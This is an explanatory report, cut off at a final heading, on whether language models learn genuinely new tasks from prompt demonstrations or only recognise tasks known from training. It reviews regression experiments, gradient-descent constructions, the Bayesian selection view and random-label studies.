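# Can language models learn tasks from context that were absent from their training data?

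## What in-context learning is, and what can be new about a task

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In a stage called pretraining, its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it becomes good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. They usually train it further before release, for instance to make it follow instructions. A user then gives the model a piece of text, the prompt, and the model continues it. The weights don't change during ordinary use.

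In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. The term became common through Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. Instead of retraining GPT-3 for each job, Brown and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 of them, and had the model complete one more. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a miniature version:

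```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir". Each complete line is a demonstration, which pairs an input ("hello") with its label ("bonjour"). A label is any correct output, such as a French word, a category or a number. The unfinished line holds the query. The prompt contains no instruction to translate and no mention of French, so the pairs are the only indication of what the user wants.

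Brown and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations to see whether they help. When the task was to remove random symbols from inside a word, performance rose with the number of demonstrations, and more steeply in large models than in small ones. Lampinen and colleagues would extend the term "in-context learning" to cover adapting to instructions, to explanations, or to an earlier phrase that settles what a pronoun refers to. The dispute over new tasks has mostly been about demonstrations.

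The French prompt also shows why the word "learning" is contentious. Brown and colleagues thought it clear that a model must learn to translate during pretraining. If so, the two demonstrations only indicate which existing skill to apply. This is task recognition, in which the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows. In task learning, the model uses the demonstrated pairs to acquire a mapping it did not already have. Either process could produce the correct answer, "au revoir".

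Brown and colleagues left the question open and described a spectrum. At one end, the training set contains examples from exactly the same distribution as the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They suspected that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words lay near that end. Four years later, the disagreement was between two theories, which Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) described in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. One is that in-context learning consists of pattern-matching heuristics that the model acquired in training and that remain closely tied to the training data. The other is that training produces a network that runs its own learning algorithm on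 whatever the prompt contains. Anwar and colleagues care about the answer because a prompt might give a deployed model dangerous new abilities or bypass its safeguards, which is hard to predict without knowing how in-context learning works.

### Tasks, and distributions over tasks

A task here means one input–label distribution. It consists of P(X), which describes the inputs that occur and how often, and P(Y|X), which describes how labels depend on inputs. When film reviews are sorted into "positive" and "negative", P(X) covers the reviews that turn up, and P(Y|X) is the rule by which enthusiastic ones are labelled "positive". Switching to restaurant reviews changes P(X). Experimenters can also keep the reviews and change the labels. They can flip them, so that "positive" marks the negative reviews and vice versa, or replace them with words unrelated to the classes, such as "foo" and "bar".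 In each case they compare the model's score with chance level, the score expected from guessing according to class frequencies, which is 50 per cent for two equally common labels and 10 per cent for ten.

A task family is a set of tasks of one form, such as all linear functions or all problems of telling two authors apart. A training program that produces many tasks needs a way to choose them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. They define a task as a probability distribution ρ over input–label pairs, and use a second probability distribution, P, over tasks. They call P a meta-distribution, though most of this literature calls it a task distribution. In their idealised pretraining, the program draws T tasks from P and then N pairs from each task. At test time it draws another task, shows the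 model k pairs from it, and asks for the label of one further input. The model's expected error is averaged first over the pairs within a task and then over the tasks.

So testing a model on a task it wasn't trained on is routine in this framework, and the upper level stays the same as in training. The upper level changes when test tasks come from a different distribution, Q. For that case, Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error with an additional term that depends on the distance between P and Q.

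The phrase "a new distribution" is therefore ambiguous. A task is a distribution over input-output pairs, so any unfamiliar task is a new distribution in that sense, even if it comes from the same distribution over tasks as the training tasks. A researcher who reports that a model "generalised to a new distribution" could mean that the task was new or that the distribution over tasks was new, and the second claim is much stronger.

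The support of a task distribution is the set of tasks to which it gives non-zero probability. (In a continuous family, any single task has probability zero, so a task is in the support if every small neighbourhood around it has non-zero probability.) A new task instance is a particular task that never occurred in training but comes from a task distribution that training covered. A new task distribution is one weighted towards tasks that had little or no probability in training, so it can be new even if its tasks were in the training support. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) similarly points out that an instruction in a prompt may have appeared with its intended task during pretraining, but too rarely for the model to connect the two reliably.

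### One cone and six kinds of novelty

A small mathematical example shows the differences. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only on linear functions. Each input x is a list of ten random numbers, and each task is a list of ten weights, w, which can be pictured as an arrow of length one. The label, y = w·x, is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its weight, with a little random noise in some runs. For every prompt, the training program picks an arrow at random from those within a fixed angle of a chosen axis, so the possible arrows fill a cone. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models, with angles from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. The example here uses the 30-degree model, reduced to two dimensions so that the sums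 fit on a line.

If the axis points along the first coordinate, an arrow 20 degrees from it is w = (0.94, 0.34). The demonstrations (1, 0) → 0.94 and (0, 1) → 0.34 give both weights, so the right answer for the query (2, 1) is 2 × 0.94 + 0.34 = 2.22. An experimenter can change this test in several ways.

| What is new at test time | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Inside the training support? |
|---|---|---|---|
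| Fresh x values, familiar w | same | same | yes |
| Inputs on a different scale | changed | same | the rule is, the inputs are not |
| Another w inside the cone | same | new | yes |
| A w outside the cone | same | new | no, though still linear |
| y = x squared | same | new | no, and not linear |
| Renamed outputs | same | same classes, new names | depends on whether names count |

The smallest change is to use new x values alone. If the arrow (0.94, 0.34) occurred in training, a correct answer on new x values shows that the model has not merely stored input–label pairs. But it may still have stored the arrow and used the demonstrations to pick it from other stored arrows, which would be task recognition.

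Now suppose the arrow is 11 degrees from the axis and was never used in training, which makes this a new task instance. Success rules out a simple lookup if the experimenter measures the error finely enough. In two dimensions, 31 stored arrows spaced two degrees apart would put every arrow in the cone within one degree of a stored one, and a model that always used the nearest would miss the answer to the query (2, 1) by at most 0.04. In ten dimensions, covering the cone this closely would take far more than a short list of arrows. A model that does better than such a lookup has worked out a mapping that was not in its training data, which is task learning in one sense. A sceptic can reply that training consisted of exactly such problems, so the model already had the family and merely filled in two numbers. Much of the argument about language models is over whether "a mapping the model did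 not already have" refers to the particular function or to the family.

The reply is weaker when the arrow is outside the cone. Let w = (0, 1), at 90 degrees. The demonstrations become (1, 0) → 0 and (0, 1) → 1, and the right answer for (2, 1) is 1. A model that can only choose among arrows in the cone picks the nearest one, (0.87, 0.50) at the edge, and answers 2.23. Goddard and colleagues describe this as one way a model could fail. A model that answers 1 has some procedure that works beyond the region its training covered. In their experiments, whether a model could do this depended on the width of its cone. The test tasks here form a new task distribution, although all are linear.

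Suppose the label is the square of the first coordinate, a rule outside the linear family. The demonstrations (1, 0) → 1 and (0, 1) → 0 fit this rule, but they fit the arrow (1, 0) equally well, and that arrow lies on the axis of the cone. For the query (2, 1), the squared rule gives 4 and the linear rule gives 2, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer either. Adding the demonstration (3, 0) → 9 excludes every linear rule, since no arrow can send (1, 0) to 1 and (3, 0) to 9. A model that then answers 4, and also squares the first coordinate of other inputs, has learned a function that was absent from its training. Its procedure for doing so must still come from training, because nothing else has shaped the weights. The model might, for example, average the labels of the demonstrations closest to the query, which approximates almost any smooth function fairly well given enough demonstrations.

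### New inputs and new names

A change in the inputs can hurt predictions more than a change in the rule linking input to label. Under the strict definition, inputs on a different scale make a new task even if the rule stays the same, because P(X) is part of the task. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyzes the consequences for a very simple transformer with a single layer. The network averages the products of x and y over the demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, this average is close to Λw, where w holds the weights of the linear rule and the matrix Λ measures how widely the inputs spread. The network then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix which, after training, approximates the inverse of Λ. This cancels Λ and leaves w, so the prediction is right even for an unfamiliar w.

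Doubling every input in the demonstrations increases the average to 4Λw but leaves the fixed matrix unchanged, so the network's answer to the query (2, 1) is about 8.9 instead of 2.22. Such a model can handle a new rule but fails on new inputs. A failure after a change in P(X) is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot learn new mappings, and success with familiar inputs does not guarantee success with unfamiliar ones.

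A test prompt can also rename the outputs. Suppose the training prompts gave only the sign of w·x, as "positive" or "negative", and the test prompt uses "foo" and "bar". On a strict reading P(Y|X) has changed, since "foo" was never a label before. But the model can already draw the line between the two classes, and only has to learn from the prompt which name goes with which side. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that a model can do this by retrieval, which means finding a demonstration that resembles the query and copying its label. Training on similar problems can teach retrieval, so in their view success with unseen labels may be weak evidence of learning new tasks. It does show that the model uses the labels in the prompt, since a model that ignored them would still answer "positive" or "negative".

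Tong and colleagues make a similar distinction about the instructions in a prompt. They call an instruction unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common elsewhere. Their example is the Indian English use of "revert" to mean "reply", which a model may know mainly from programming text, where it means "undo". Drafting a reply is a familiar task, and only the way of asking for it is new. They treat a task that pretraining never contained as a separate problem. Their notation includes the outputs in the task, so using "foo" and "bar" as outputs would strictly count as a new mapping. Even so, unfamiliar notation for a known task is less new than an unknown task.

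The same separation appears in work on images. *Beyond Model Size* (2026) tests a small vision model on three tasks. The first is edge detection, which the model was trained on, but with a slightly different set of pictures. The second is a segmentation task whose answers use a new colour code, white for the object and black for the background. The third is adding colour to black-and-white pictures, which the model was never trained to do.

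### Conflicting uses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers commonly call a test out-of-distribution when it differs from training, but they disagree about how much it must differ. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of that field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) consider a model trained on linear problems from a list of k weight vectors. If the test uses new data with a vector on the list, they call it retrieval, or in-distribution generalisation. If the vector is not on the list, they call the test out-of-distribution and describe it as "true" in-context learning. Goddard and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" only for vectors outside the region from which training drew. If that region includes a vector at 11 degrees that training never used, a test on that vector is out-of-distribution for Maleki and colleagues but in-distribution for Goddard and colleagues, even with the same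 network, prompt and answer.

Both usages are reasonable, but they differ on whether "the training distribution" means the finite list of tasks that the model saw or the process that generated the list. If a program reuses the same few vectors throughout training, the list is the distribution's support, and a new vector falls outside it. If the program draws a fresh vector from the cone for every prompt, it is more natural to treat the process as the distribution. A reader who applies a result from one convention to the other may mistake success on an unlisted vector for evidence about tasks from a region that training never covered.

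Wang and colleagues often use "task" for what this report calls a task family. They count a linear function with new weights as an unseen instance of the same task, and consider a test out-of-distribution only when the type of function changes, such as from linear to quadratic. *Beyond Model Size* treats "previously unseen" tasks and tasks outside the pretraining task distribution as the same thing.

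The confusion extends beyond in-context learning. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the habit of defining "out-of-distribution" as any difference in distribution, and propose four more specific types instead. They warn that researchers may believe they have made general progress on out-of-distribution data when it holds only in limited cases.

### The question, and three experiments

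In late 2026, Tong and colleagues still described existing theory as leaving unclear whether a language model can learn, from its prompt, a task that was absent from its training data. There are two questions here. One is whether a model can handle a new instance of a familiar kind of task, and the other is whether it can handle tasks from a distribution that its training did not cover. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

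In the linear example, anyone can tell which of the two a test addresses, because the experimenter drew the cone. This is harder to tell for a commercial language model, because its training text comes from a huge variety of sources and there is no list of the tasks it contains. The text may well include word lists in two languages, quizzes with answers and tables of numbers. This is why tests of these models face the standing objection of task contamination, which is that the training data may contain examples of the same or a similar task even if it doesn't contain the test items.

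Most of the argument has been about three experiments. Wang and colleagues cite the studies behind them as reports that real language models can solve constructed tasks "likely unseen" in pretraining. In the first, models classify texts under meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", and must work out from the demonstrations what the labels stand for. In the second, they identify which of two people wrote each of a set of private messages. In the third, they see pairs of numbers from a non-linear function and predict the output for another input. The labels, messages and particular functions may all be new to the model, but the dispute is over whether the tasks themselves are new.

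## The case that models learn new tasks from examples

Researchers who think that language models can learn new tasks from a prompt usually start from meta-learning, or learning to learn. On their account, pretraining teaches the network a general way of learning from examples, along with many facts and skills. The network can then use it to learn a mapping from the example pairs in the prompt, even if the task never came up in training.

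In 2020, Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in terms of meta-learning, with an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is pretraining, which changes the weights. The inner loop runs within a single piece of text and leaves the weights unchanged. Training documents sometimes repeat a small task, such as a run of sums, and a network that picks up the pattern from the first few items will predict the rest better. Larger models improved more steeply with demonstrations, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that they are better meta-learners. But they deliberately used "meta-learning" to cover recognizing familiar patterns as well as learning new tasks, so the term doesn't commit them to either explanation.

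Lampinen and colleagues propose a very general version of the idea, that some in-context learning will arise from any training sequences in which earlier parts help to predict later ones. Their simplest example is a network trained to repeat a list of numbers after a delay. The network can also repeat lists that never occurred in training, so it has learned something novel, but only in a weak sense, because it was trained to repeat lists. The researchers who ran the private-message experiment make a stronger claim, that language models learn "truly novel" tasks.

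### Training a network to learn functions

To know exactly which tasks a network had met in training, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on artificial prompts, with no text at all. For each prompt, their program draws a random function f and some random inputs, and writes out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The network has to predict each label from the pairs before it. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the squared error, averaged over prompts and over positions in the prompt:

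```
average over prompts of

  1/(k+1) · Σ [ M_θ(x₁, f(x₁), ..., xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) ]²     (i = 0 to k)
```

Here M_θ(...) is the network's answer. The function changes with every prompt, so the network can do well only by using the pairs in the prompt. The main network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, for a total of 32 million functions.

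Garg and colleagues count a network as having learned a class of functions in context if its average error over a particular distribution of functions and inputs is below a chosen threshold. A network can therefore meet the definition and still fail on functions that this distribution rarely produces.

They began with linear functions of 20 numbers, drawing each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero. The best possible method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error on the demonstrations. When there are too few demonstrations to determine the weights, it chooses the smallest weights that fit. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches 0 after 20 demonstrations. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, and it was also close to that of least squares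 with fewer than 20.

Garg and colleagues also checked whether the network could have stored weight vectors in training and then picked the best match. Even with a perfect choice among all 32 million vectors, the error would be about 0.2, hundreds of times what the network achieved. They then trained another network on only 10,000 distinct vectors. The best match among these would give an error of about 0.5, yet this network did almost as well as the first, so it wasn't looking up stored vectors.

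Three more families of functions were then tested, with a separate network for each. The first consists of sparse linear functions, in which only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. The second consists of decision trees, which make four checks in turn, each on whether some input number is positive, and then give the value at the end of the branch. The third consists of small neural networks with one layer of 100 hidden units.

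| Family | Demonstrations | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours zero weights) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 (XGBoost, given only the signs of the inputs) |
| Two-layer networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same design, trained on the demonstrations) |

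The result for trees looks the most impressive because the transformer clearly beat XGBoost, a widely used general-purpose tool. Part of the transformer's advantage may have come from training on millions of trees of exactly this shape, since XGBoost isn't specialized for them.

### What was new at test time

In the main tests, the function and the inputs were new but came from the same distributions as in training. The networks worked out specific functions that they had not been trained on, but each network had been trained only on the family of functions used in its test.

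Garg and colleagues also tested the linear network on functions whose weights they had tripled. The training distribution could technically produce weight vectors this long, but 32 million draws practically never would, so the tripled vectors formed a new task distribution. The error after 40 demonstrations rose to 0.028, which is still small. Tripling the inputs instead raised it to 0.58, so this network, like the single-layer one described earlier, generalized better to unfamiliar rules than to unfamiliar inputs.

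Another test is evidence that a network does more than average the labels of nearby demonstrations. Garg and colleagues gave all the demonstration inputs in a prompt the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but drew the query without that restriction, so it usually lay far from all of them. The error after 40 demonstrations was 0.004, much lower than averaging the nearest neighbours would give.

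They also tested the model trained on two-layer networks on linear functions. Its error fell from 0.34 after 20 demonstrations to 0.01 after 100, more slowly than least squares but at a similar rate to an ordinary two-layer network trained on the same pairs. A linear function is a special case of a two-layer network (two hidden units are enough to build one), so the test tasks were extremely rare in training but still belonged to the training family. Later experiments use test families that differ more from the training family.

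### How a forward pass can carry out a learning algorithm

A network with fixed weights can learn from new examples in the way a spreadsheet formula can fit a trend line to new data. The line changes with the data even though the formula stays the same. The claim is that training can put a formula of this kind into a transformer, and that a forward pass (one run of the network over a prompt) evaluates it.

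The best-understood candidate is gradient descent, the method by which developers train neural networks in the first place. It starts with some weights w, measures the error, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For linear regression on N demonstrations, the error and one step of size η are:

```
L(w) = 1/(2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Δw   = −(η/N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ
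```

If w starts at zero, the step is just Δw = (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q after this step is then:

```
Δw·x_q = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)
```

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt, can compute this sum directly. Each position supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the position that needs an answer with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose the key is the input xᵢ, the value is the label yᵢ, and closeness is the product xᵢ·x_q. If the layer also multiplies its total by η/N, its output is exactly the prediction above, even though the weights w never appear anywhere in the network.

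The earlier example had the demonstrations (1, 0) → 0.94 and (0, 1) → 0.34 and the query (2, 1), for which the right answer is 2.22. With η = 1, the layer computes ½ × (0.94 × 2 + 0.34 × 1) = 1.11, half the right answer. The same layer can also subtract the part of each demonstration's label that this step already accounts for, leaving 0.47 and 0.17. A second layer of the same kind uses these remainders to raise the answer to 1.67, and a third raises it to 1.94. With η = 2, a single layer would give 2.22, but only because of the particular inputs in this example.

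This construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Unlike a standard transformer, it leaves out the softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one, and it puts each input and its label in the same position. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) treats both differences, along with the restriction to linear regression, as limits on what the construction can explain. The shared position is easier to fix than the missing softmax, because an extra attention layer can first copy each label into its input's position.

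### Whether training finds such weights

A proof that suitable weights exist shows what the architecture can do. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) prove that a standard transformer, softmax included, can take a gradient step. It can also perform ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights, by taking in one demonstration at a time. They say the proofs show how large a network needs to be to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

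There is good evidence that training small networks on regression prompts can produce weights that implement gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax and compared it with their hand-built one. After a simple rescaling, the two sets of weights matched, and a layer using their average performed equally well. When the test inputs covered a wider range than in training, the error of both layers rose quickly because the step size suited only the training range. A network that has learned an algorithm can therefore still fail on a new distribution. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent and behaved more like a variant that corrects for unevenly spread inputs.

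This simple case has also been studied mathematically. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible single layer takes one gradient step and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, as the single-layer network described earlier does. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni proved in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) that training a similar layer produces such weights, given a suitable starting point and one weight that is held fixed. The trained layer can then estimate weight vectors that did not appear in training. Running the layer repeatedly improves the estimate, but can make it worse if the test inputs vary in directions that were scarce in training.

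Training can also produce algorithms other than gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers of different depths on linear functions of eight numbers. One-layer networks made predictions closest to those of a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the labels were noisy, the large networks behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for the noise and the typical weights in training. They had therefore also learned which tasks to expect. A separate probe found traces of the calculation inside the network, recovering the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12.

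### From regression networks to language models

All of these networks were trained only on regression prompts, and extending the findings to models trained on text is much less secure. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes that extension. It argues that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent and that demonstrations change their behaviour much as fine-tuning (further training on examples) does.

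Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disagreed. They pointed out that some matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, whereas the real matrices are far denser. They then gave LLaMA-7B the same demonstrations in the prompt and through fine-tuning, and compared the words it ranked most likely. The results of the two methods agreed less than those of two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt also affects the model's output, but makes no difference to a gradient step computed on all of them at once. When fine-tuned on eight demonstrations, the model sorted news stories by topic with only 42 per cent accuracy, and it reached 69 per cent with 512. Prompting generally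 did better with few examples, and they suggest this may be because the model recognises the task and uses what it learned in pretraining.

This is strong evidence against the specific claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a learned algorithm in general. A model could run some other procedure, or it could run gradient descent on a small internal model. Shen and colleagues could test only a few likely locations for such an internal model. Their datasets were also standard classification problems, on which prior knowledge helps, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar mappings. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still described the role of gradient descent in pretrained models as debated, and Garg and colleagues had left open how far their own findings apply to language models.

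### What the position predicts

If a language model has a general learning procedure, its performance on any mapping from inputs to outputs should keep improving with more demonstrations until they determine the answer or the model reaches the limit of its capacity. It should learn arbitrary names for classes and, with enough demonstrations, follow flipped labels even when they contradict what it learned in training.

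Learning any mapping from examples is a demanding requirement. If the labels follow a curve, the error of a network that has learned only linear regression will level off at that of the best straight line, however many example pairs it sees. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can fit sine waves by first transforming the inputs and then taking a gradient step on the result, but it learns the transformation during training. How quickly a model improves should therefore depend on how well the mapping suits what it learned before.

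Task recognition would also produce a rising curve, since extra demonstrations make a known task easier to identify. The two accounts differ in where the curve should flatten. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a network choosing among 32 million stored vectors would have stopped improving at an error of about 0.2, however long the prompt. The corresponding test for a language model is whether more demonstrations raise its score above the best it could get by applying a task it already knows.

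## The case that models select or combine tasks they already know

Demonstrations could help even a model that has no general way of learning from examples. On the selection view, in-context learning is only task recognition, meaning that the demonstrations help the model identify which task to perform among those it already learned. The best-known version treats this as Bayesian inference, in which the model assigns a probability to each task it learned in training and updates these probabilities based on the prompt.

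### The prompt as evidence about a task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", which governs what tends to follow what. Short biographies, for example, usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding sentences. The same inference helps when a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The first two sentences indicate that a nationality follows each name, so the model answers "Polish".

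Its prediction is an average over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

```
P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)     (over all tasks)
```

The weight P(task | prompt), called the posterior, is proportional to the task's prior multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task. The prior reflects how common the task was in pretraining.

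Suppose a model knows two rules for labelling film reviews. The usual rule has a prior probability of 0.9, and the flipped rule, which labels good reviews "negative", has a prior probability of 0.1. Under either rule, 10 per cent of labels are wrong. A demonstration that fits the flipped rule has probability 0.9 under that rule and 0.1 under the usual one, so it multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by 9.

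| Demonstrations, all fitting the flipped rule | Odds, flipped to usual | Posterior of the flipped rule | Probability of a flipped label for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Three demonstrations reverse the model's answer, although it had already learned both rules. Rarer rules need more evidence. With a prior of one in a million, the flipped rule would need seven demonstrations to reach odds of nearly 5 to 1. A rule with a prior of zero stays at zero however many demonstrations are given, because each one only multiplies the odds by nine.

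Xie and colleagues rule out this last case by assuming that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining data. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, the prediction becomes as good as possible. The proof is difficult because prompts jump between unrelated topics in ways that ordinary text doesn't. A prompt might go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography of Einstein wouldn't do, and every such jump adds noise to the inference. The theorem therefore requires the evidence inside each demonstration to outweigh the noise from the jumps. Longer demonstrations make this easier because their inputs also carry evidence about the concept.

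To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language from five concepts. Each was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a word at each one. Networks trained on 1,000 documents in this language were more accurate when prompts contained more or longer demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the theory would suggest. But training on only five concepts does little to favor a more general method. Garg and colleagues' networks, which were trained on millions of functions, did far better on new ones. The failure is therefore good evidence that pure selection can arise, but weak evidence that models trained on varied text are limited to it.

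Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted the artificial language equally well, but the 16-layer network was more accurate at in-context learning (85 per cent against 81 in one setting). The theory cannot explain this difference because it deals only with the pretraining data.

Selection and learning are also more alike than they sound, because a prior can cover infinitely many tasks. If it covers all linear functions, with normally distributed weights and noisy labels, averaging over the posterior gives exactly ridge regression with the best penalty. Akyürek and colleagues' large networks came to resemble this method. A predictor with this prior can infer weight vectors that never occurred in training, but it cannot fit a curve, because the prior gives curves zero probability.

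It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real models. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports Gabriel Poesia's objection that although a Bayesian predictor may achieve the lowest possible error, a network with the same error need not behave like one. Ferenc Huszár objects that the theory makes very strong assumptions about how the prompt's task relates to the pretraining data. He also thinks the task the theory analyses is closer to completing a sequence than to classification.

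Tong and colleagues make Poesia's point more precise. The pretraining objective rewards good predictions on text that pretraining can produce, but it does not constrain predictions for prompts with zero probability. A network could match the Bayesian predictor on every training prompt and still do something different, perhaps better, on an unsupported task. Some small transformers do, as a later section describes. The zero in the worked example therefore limits an ideal predictor, but experiments are needed to determine whether it limits a given network.

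### Random labels

A finding in real language models made the selection view prominent. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the task's label set, so a glowing review was as likely to be labeled "negative" as "positive". A classifier trained on such data in the ordinary way would learn nothing about how labels depend on inputs.

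The experiments used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. Each model scored answers in two ways, by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label. The six models with two scoring methods each are counted as 12 models. The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but the two largest models were tested on only six of the 26. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations.

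Correct demonstrations were generally much better than none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the demonstrations kept 92 to 100 per cent of their benefit in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10 points. Using more than eight demonstrations made little difference, whether the labels were correct or random.

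Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated news collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from inputs. Leaving out either the inputs or the labels removed most or all of the benefit of the demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how the two are laid out. They wrote that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, their models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They accepted that the models do learn in a looser sense that includes adapting to a format. They also suggested that in-context learning may fail on tasks whose input–label relation the model did not already capture in pretraining.

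Sewon Min went further in an interview with The Gradient, saying that if learning means gaining an ability the model lacked before, it has to involve updates to the weights. By that definition, no experiment with fixed weights could show learning, so part of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Experiments can still settle which mappings a model can follow from the prompt.

In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab connected these results to the Bayesian theory. Random labels remove one source of evidence about the task, but the inputs, the list of possible labels and the format remain, and they may be enough to identify it. This explanation works only if perverse labellings are very improbable to begin with, which is plausible for film reviews. In the two-rule example, more than half of 16 random labels will fit the flipped rule in about 40 per cent of prompts, which is enough to raise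 its odds from 1:9 to at least 9:1. A model with those priors would often give the wrong answer. If the flipped rule had a prior of one in a million, random labels would make it the more probable rule in fewer than 4 per cent of prompts.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the finding itself. They note that Min and colleagues measured only which answer the model ranked highest, which misses changes in the model's certainty. If its probability for the right label falls from 95 to 55 per cent, its accuracy on a two-way choice is unchanged. Min and colleagues also mostly used 16 demonstrations and tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights. Some of their scores may have been close to chance, where random labels can do little harm.

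Kossen and colleagues repeated the test on nine classification tasks with models from the LLaMA and Falcon families, using every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as the prompt could hold. They measured log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct label. Where a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood, and the drop grew as the prompt got longer. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 2, the strongest model in the test, log likelihood fell on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on film reviews, which means (with natural logarithms) that the typical probability of the correct label shrank by about 40 per cent. It was 0.80 on news topics, or about 55 per cent, but only 0.04 on one set of sentence pairs. Accuracy fell less consistently, though for some LLaMA models it fell close to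 the level of guessing.

This is convincing evidence that models use the pairing of inputs and labels. There was a hint of it in Min and colleagues' data, where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when its labels were random. But it is not evidence against selection, because a Bayesian predictor uses the pairing too. Suppose the model in the two-rule example also knows a third kind of text, in which labels are random. If 16 labels split evenly between the two rules, they are about 3,500 times more probable under random labelling than under the usual rule. The predictor would soon treat the labels as random and become less certain of its answers, and Kossen and colleagues did observe growing uncertainty. They also found that models never fully lost their preference for the usual labels when the prompt flipped them, which the next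 section discusses.

### New tasks from known parts

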